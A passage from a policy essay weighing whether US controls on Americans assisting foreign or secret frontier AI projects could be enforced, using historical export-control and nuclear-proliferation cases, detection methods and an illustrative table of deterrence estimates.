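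Prosecutors also need proof, and in these cases much of it came from what the men had written or told people. US investigators first noticed Duggan through his emails to Su, who later recruited Brown. The FBI obtained encrypted messages in which Brown discussed the work and his pay of about $18,000 a month. Griffith talked to the FBI voluntarily before his arrest. In Schaab's case, much of the story emerged only after 1995, when Iraq gave international inspectors papers from its weapons program.

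Su's role suggests that recruiters are a weak point. A recruiter who hires many foreign experts keeps messages from all of them, so investigators who get into one account can find the other experts. An AI laboratory that recruited Americans through an agency would run the same risk. One that approached a few former colleagues in person and kept its records on its own machines would be much harder to investigate from abroad.

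The existing inspection system would not help much with advice, because a conversation about a training run leaves nothing to inspect. With the host government's permission, officers can visit a warehouse and see whether a machine is still there. Commerce carried out 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, mostly through officers based at US embassies, and all but 54 took place after a shipment. Mondaq reports that Commerce wants 40 more officers abroad.

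### Is an unenforceable law pointless?

The law may still deter an American who could avoid arrest by moving to Shenzhen. Once prosecutors charged her, she could not go home, even for a parent's funeral, without risking prison. Attending conferences in London or Sydney might also be risky, as might changing planes in any country with a U.S. extradition treaty. Many American employers would never hire her again.

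These consequences are serious for a researcher in her thirties who has family and a house in California and good job offers from companies doing legal work. They are more serious if her spouse does not want to move. An offer from a foreign laboratory would have to make up for all this, and she would have to believe that the job would last.

People who already have a life in the other country lose much less. A naturalized American who grew up in Shanghai, and whose parents still live there, might care little that he could no longer visit San Francisco. He could also give up his US citizenship, which would free him from the US-person rules from then on. Money may not change the mind of someone who believes in the foreign project or thinks the American ban is wrong.

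The threat of losing an American career means little to someone whose career at home is already over, as Brown's was. UPS had fired him, aviation regulators had revoked his pilot's license, and two military contractors had dismissed him from instructor jobs. He told a friend that it was "killing" him to think his flying was finished.

Researchers might feel something similar if a government barred their companies from frontier AI, because the work they trained for would no longer be legal at home. Most could still find well-paid jobs elsewhere in the software industry, which Brown could not do in aviation. But a few would care more about the research than the pay, and they may be the people a foreign laboratory most wants to hire.

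The losses that come with exile also depend on the government finding out. An engineer who moves openly to a laboratory in Shenzhen has to expect questions. One who secretly gives advice for two hours a week from her home in Singapore keeps her passport, her savings and her holidays in California unless somebody discovers her. The chance of detection deters her, but it is probably low for advice given in private.

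The court cases cannot show how many people the law deters, because people who turned down a foreign job out of fear never appear in them. The American staff who stopped work at Chinese chip companies in 2022 are better evidence of deterrence, but only among people who work openly for known employers.

If an engineer who has been publicly charged will face prison on her return whether she works at the foreign laboratory for one more month or ten more years, exile also gives her no reason to quit. A government could give her one by promising lighter treatment to people who quit by a certain date and tell investigators what they did.

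## Whether the controls would keep help from foreign and secret AI projects

Suppose Congress closed the gaps in current law and made it a crime for Americans to help foreign frontier AI projects without a license. The argument that this law would hold a project back has five premises:

1. The project needs experts from outside.
2. The law binds enough of those experts.
3. The government can detect their help.
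4. The threat of punishment changes what they decide to do.
5. Nobody else can replace them.

The argument depends on all five claims, but each can be partly true. For example, a project might badly need outsiders in its first year but hardly need them in its third.

### What outsiders know

DeepSeek is the obvious evidence that a foreign laboratory can succeed without outside experts. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the Chinese company trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.788 million hours of chip time. That is about one-eleventh of what the comparable Llama 3.1 model took, and DeepSeek used less powerful chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but it built a model near the frontier in a country that could not freely buy the best American chips.

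DeepSeek relied on other people's ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 listed for its own model, and it could read about the other twelve in published papers. Barnett suspects that even five overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

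Papers leave out a good deal, however. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Someone who has worked at a leading company knows some of these failures. A rich laboratory could discover them by repeating the large experiments, but a project hiding a few hundred chips could not. Outside experts are therefore probably most useful to projects short of computing power, which include most secret ones.

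Barnett's estimate that about half of the innovations needed eight H100 chips or fewer counts only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each method. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale.

The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled each year. If that continued, developing the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. On this trend, a secret project that ran its own experiments would become easier to find, and it would have more reason to recruit people who remembered the results of experiments done elsewhere. But Barnett also expects researchers who are short of chips to adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping the bad ones sooner.

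### Whom the law would bind

Scher's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers covers the whole world, and a rule on US persons binds only some of them. The rule's effect on a particular project depends on how many of the people it wants to hire are US persons. A Chinese laboratory that recruits from Chinese universities would lose very little. A new laboratory in the Gulf that planned to hire most of its senior staff from San Francisco might lose nearly all of them.

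The same law could therefore cripple one project and barely affect another, equally dangerous one. It would hinder newcomers most, because they have not yet trained their own people.

### A Soviet weapons scientist in Iran

A case from the history of nuclear weapons can test the argument, though its main facts are in dispute. Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for about thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret Soviet nuclear weapons center, and became an expert on explosions that send a shock wave inward. Such explosions can set off a nuclear bomb or turn graphite into tiny diamonds for industrial polishing. In 1995, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he was looking for work and offered Iran's embassy his skill in making the diamonds.

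The IAEA (2011), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. It had "strong indications" that his work helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, which could be used in a nuclear weapon, and equipment for monitoring tests of the system. The agency did not name the expert, but RFE/RL identified him as Danilenko. He told RFE/RL that he had lectured only on making diamonds and understood nothing about nuclear physics.

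Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, argues that expertise like his could have saved Iran years of research, but accepts that public sources do not reveal how much he shared. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* reports that the agency's 2015 assessment found Iran's weapons work had not advanced beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills. If Danilenko did speed up the program, it was therefore still at an early stage.

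The agency confirmed Danilenko's stay in Iran through three separate routes, including Danilenko himself, and published this about nine years after he left. It is much harder to establish what he said in his lectures. Gorwitz reports that Danilenko told the agency he could not exclude that Iran had used his information for other purposes. Investigators would have the same trouble with an AI engineer. They could use airline records to establish that she visited a laboratory, but not what she told its staff about training a model.

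A ban on working for a named organization would partly avoid this problem. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told RFE/RL that the man who hired Danilenko ran the Physics Research Center, which was then in charge of Iran's secret nuclear work. Under a ban on working for that center, a prosecutor would not have had to prove that a lecture on diamonds was really about detonators, but whoever wrote the ban would have had to know in 1996 what the center was doing.

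### Finding out who is helping

Iran Times' *IAEA says Iran tinkers with bomb* relays a Washington Post report that there was no evidence the Russian government knew what Danilenko was doing. It also mentions news stories about Iranian scientists inviting many Russian nuclear scientists by email to lecture in Tehran. Each recipient could have warned his government. A law on AI assistance could require researchers to report such approaches, which would be a much lighter duty than applying for permission to work.

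Several of the 28 verification mechanisms that Scher catalogs would help find people as well as machines. Governments could use financial intelligence to notice hiring and AI chip rentals, interview researchers and people close to them, and protect whistleblowers. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

Money might bring more whistleblowers forward. Scher's model is the whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar program for AI whistleblowers would need its own budget, because a secret project in another country might never pay a fine.

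Scher also suggests sting operations, in which government agents pose as recruiters for a secret project. These could deter even people the agents never approach, because an engineer who received a real offer could not be sure it wasn't a sting. A secret project could get around this by recruiting through someone the engineer already knew and trusted.

Large projects are the easiest to discover because more people know about them, and researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Whistleblowers and written records are least useful for detecting a single adviser who talks to one friend at a foreign laboratory. The friend is the only likely whistleblower, and he has no reason to report her.

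### Prison or a salary

Scher's speculative guess is that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. That would be a strong deterrent effect, but if 5,000 technical staff represent the present effort at the top companies, the remainder would still equal the work of 50 to 500 people. The higher figure is in the same range as the number of people commonly thought critical to frontier development, although those who continued would not necessarily be the critical ones and would probably not all be in one place.

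Scher says the guess depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. The guess also assumes an international agreement, under which investors would withdraw their money and the work would carry a stigma. An American who took a job in a country outside the agreement would find the work legal, well funded and probably admired. Only the law at home would be left to deter her, so the guess is too optimistic for a ban that one country adopts alone.

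Fear of prison also makes people less willing to talk. Albright said Danilenko could be in serious trouble under Russia's security laws if he admitted helping Iran's weapons program. Whether or not he did help, a threat like that makes interviews with researchers less informative.

Governments can also pay people to stay, as the International Science and Technology Center did with former Soviet weapons scientists. An organization that funds researchers' work also knows where they are and what they are supposed to be doing.

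The center already existed when Danilenko went to the Iranian embassy in 1995, but his case does not show that it failed. Scientists who accepted a grant and stayed at home did not make news, and it is hard to say which of them would otherwise have gone to Tehran. Still, Danilenko seems like someone a salary could have kept at home, since he had a rare skill, his old employer no longer wanted it, and he was looking for work.

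Few AI researchers would be in that position, since most could find other well-paid work. A government would also have to pay everyone who might be tempted, while a foreign laboratory could pay only the few people it wanted most. Paying all 5,000 technical staff $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Paying only the 500 most important would cost $250 million, but officials would have to work out who they were.

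Interesting work might keep some researchers from joining foreign or secret projects when money would not. An agreement to halt frontier research would need inspectors who could read training code and recognize a new method, and former frontier researchers would be the obvious candidates. They would still be working on hard problems, and the government would learn a good deal about what they knew. Some, though, would find inspection a poor substitute for research.

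A sensible government would use both payment and punishment, because payment works best on people who need a job, including foreigners who are not bound by American law, and punishment works best on people with a lot to lose at home.

### Who could take her place

If an engineer turns down a job at a foreign laboratory, the laboratory may hire someone from a country without such controls, train a junior employee, or learn what it needs from publications.

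Iran may have learned some of what it wanted from published work. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces part of the 2015 assessment, which refers to information that a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex matched an explosives chamber described in the foreign expert's publications. The chamber is also disputed, and Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) covers a former inspector's objections. But if the information was right, Iran could have copied some of the design from those publications, and a ban on the expert's travel would not have prevented it.

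Published AI research has so far followed close behind the leading companies, so an engineer who leaves one of them today has knowledge that soon loses much of its value. Scher suggests that if those companies kept their methods secret, outsiders would be limited to what they could learn from the open-source community, which would perhaps be several months behind.

If a halt on frontier research also stopped open development, what the engineer remembered could stay valuable for years, because nobody would be legally rediscovering the companies' unpublished methods. A control on her help would then be more useful, but it would also have to last much longer. She might forget some details in the meantime.

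### A laboratory that hires openly

When a foreign laboratory advertises jobs and puts its researchers' names on papers, the US government could easily learn from public sources who worked there and tell any US persons to apply for a license or leave. Making them comply would be harder, given the limits on arrest and extradition, but most would at least know that they were breaking the law.

If controls forced Americans to leave an open foreign laboratory, it could immediately advertise their jobs in Canada, India, Germany and elsewhere. The controls would raise its costs and might delay it while new staff learned the work. They would do lasting damage only if the Americans had knowledge that others lacked, or if other governments restricted their citizens too.

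### A private secret project

Suppose some former employees of a barred company rent servers under a false name and continue their research in Nevada. A law on foreign assistance does not cover an all-American project, so to stop them the government would have to ban the research itself.

The threat of punishment should deter secret projects most when they are inside a country with such a ban, because the police there can arrest the researchers. The researchers cannot boast about their results, publish them or use them openly to raise money, and each new recruit might report the others. They would also have trouble getting enough chips for large experiments without attracting attention. Scher expects that if poorly funded researchers who break the rules make any progress, it will be slow or come from an entirely new approach to AI.

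A tiny group with such a new approach would be the hardest to catch. It might need few chips and no outside help, so controls on help would give the government very little to enforce.

### A secret project run by the enforcing state

Scher also considers a government that signs an agreement and then builds superintelligence in secret, as the United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Its laws might bind every researcher on the project, but the officials who should enforce them would be breaking the agreement themselves. They could issue secret licenses or decline to prosecute.

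If a government ran the secret project itself, researchers would be safe from punishment for joining, but any who told foreign inspectors about it might go to prison for revealing state secrets. Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare work on such projects a serious offense, even if a superior has ordered it. The declaration might give a reluctant official some support, but it would not protect her from her own government.

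Other governments would have to provide the protection. They could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and watch for well-known researchers who stopped publishing and whose new employers nobody could identify. An agreement could also allow inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to inspect any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

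American law could still discourage Americans from joining a Chinese project, and Chinese law could discourage Chinese citizens from joining an American one. But a large country with its own AI industry needs foreign experts less, and its security officials would hesitate to let them into a secret project anyway. Controls on assistance would be more useful against a smaller state that had to import its experts.

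### An invented laboratory

The numbers in this section's example are invented. A foreign laboratory would employ 200 researchers if nobody restricted them. The share it permanently loses is the share of researchers the law binds, times the share of those bound who obey, times the share of those who obey whom the laboratory cannot replace.

If the law binds 30 percent of the laboratory's 200 staff, it covers 60 people. If 70 percent of them obey, 42 stay away. If the laboratory can replace half of those 42, it permanently loses 21 researchers, or about a tenth of its staff. The other rows use different assumptions, and the last two are for hypothetical secret projects of the same size.

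| Situation | Bound | Obey | Cannot be replaced | Researchers lost, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 30% | 70% | 50% | 21 |
| The laboratory wants few Americans | 10% | 70% | 50% | 7 |
| People help in private and expect to escape notice | 30% | 20% | 50% | 6 |
| Almost everyone obeys | 30% | 95% | 50% | 28 or 29 |
| Many other people have the same skills | 30% | 70% | 10% | 4 |
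| The skills are very rare | 30% | 70% | 90% | 38 |
| Most countries pass the same law | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90 |
| Private secret project under a domestic research ban | 100% | 95% | 50% | 95 |
| Secret project run by the enforcing state | 100% | 5% | 50% | 5 |

Under the starting guess, harsher penalties would achieve little. Even if every American obeyed, the laboratory would lose only 30 researchers, because the law would not cover 70 percent of its staff. Persuading other countries to pass the same law would do much more, because it would bar more of the staff and more of their possible replacements from working there.

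The calculation treats the shares as independent, which they probably are not. The laboratory will offer the most money to people it cannot replace, so those people may be the least likely to obey. The starting guess is that 30 of the 60 Americans are irreplaceable. If only 40 percent of those 30 obeyed, the laboratory would lose 12 researchers it could not replace, even if nearly all of the others obeyed.

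Losing a tenth of the researchers could also slow the work by more than a tenth or by less. If the missing people knew which methods fail in large training runs, the remaining staff might waste months finding out, whereas losing ordinary engineers might cause little delay. A laboratory that could reach its goal with 150 people could still reach it after losing 21 out of 200.

### When AI systems do the research

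Regardless of other countries' laws, the share of people whom a project cannot replace may soon fall because AI could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that existing AI systems could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

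As of June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement took effect. He noted that the leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, though people remained important. But a company can automate much of its coding while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

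Automation would weaken several of the argument's premises. A secret project would need fewer outside experts and could replace a missing one by running another copy of a model. It would also employ fewer people who might report it. If the hypothetical laboratory could replace 95 percent of the researchers who stayed away, the law would leave it short by two people out of 200.

Controls on people may matter more for a period before this, while AI systems can do most of the work but still need direction. One good researcher might then supervise as much research as a whole team does now, so a project that lacked such a person would gain a great deal by recruiting one.

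A shortage of computing power could also keep human experience valuable. Scher points out that researchers disagree about how much a lack of chips would hold back automated AI research. If it is a serious limit, AI systems will produce far more ideas than a small project can test, and someone who remembers how similar ideas performed in large experiments could still save the project months. The project will need that person much less if AI systems can make good progress with few experiments.

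Governments would then have to pay more attention to the models. Scher argues that a project automating forbidden research would need unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. He suggests limiting the spread of such weights through better security and rules on their release, but doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so monitoring only large data centers would leave gaps.

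Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. A government could screen every prompt at a declared data center for forbidden research, though few people would accept the same screening of researchers' private conversations. But the screening would not cover copies of the AI systems running on hidden machines.

An engineer who brought a foreign laboratory the weights of a model that could do AI research would be giving it far more than her own advice. Laws against theft, and any export control on the weights, would apply to her more directly than a law on assistance. If a company had already published such a model, the laboratory could download it without her.
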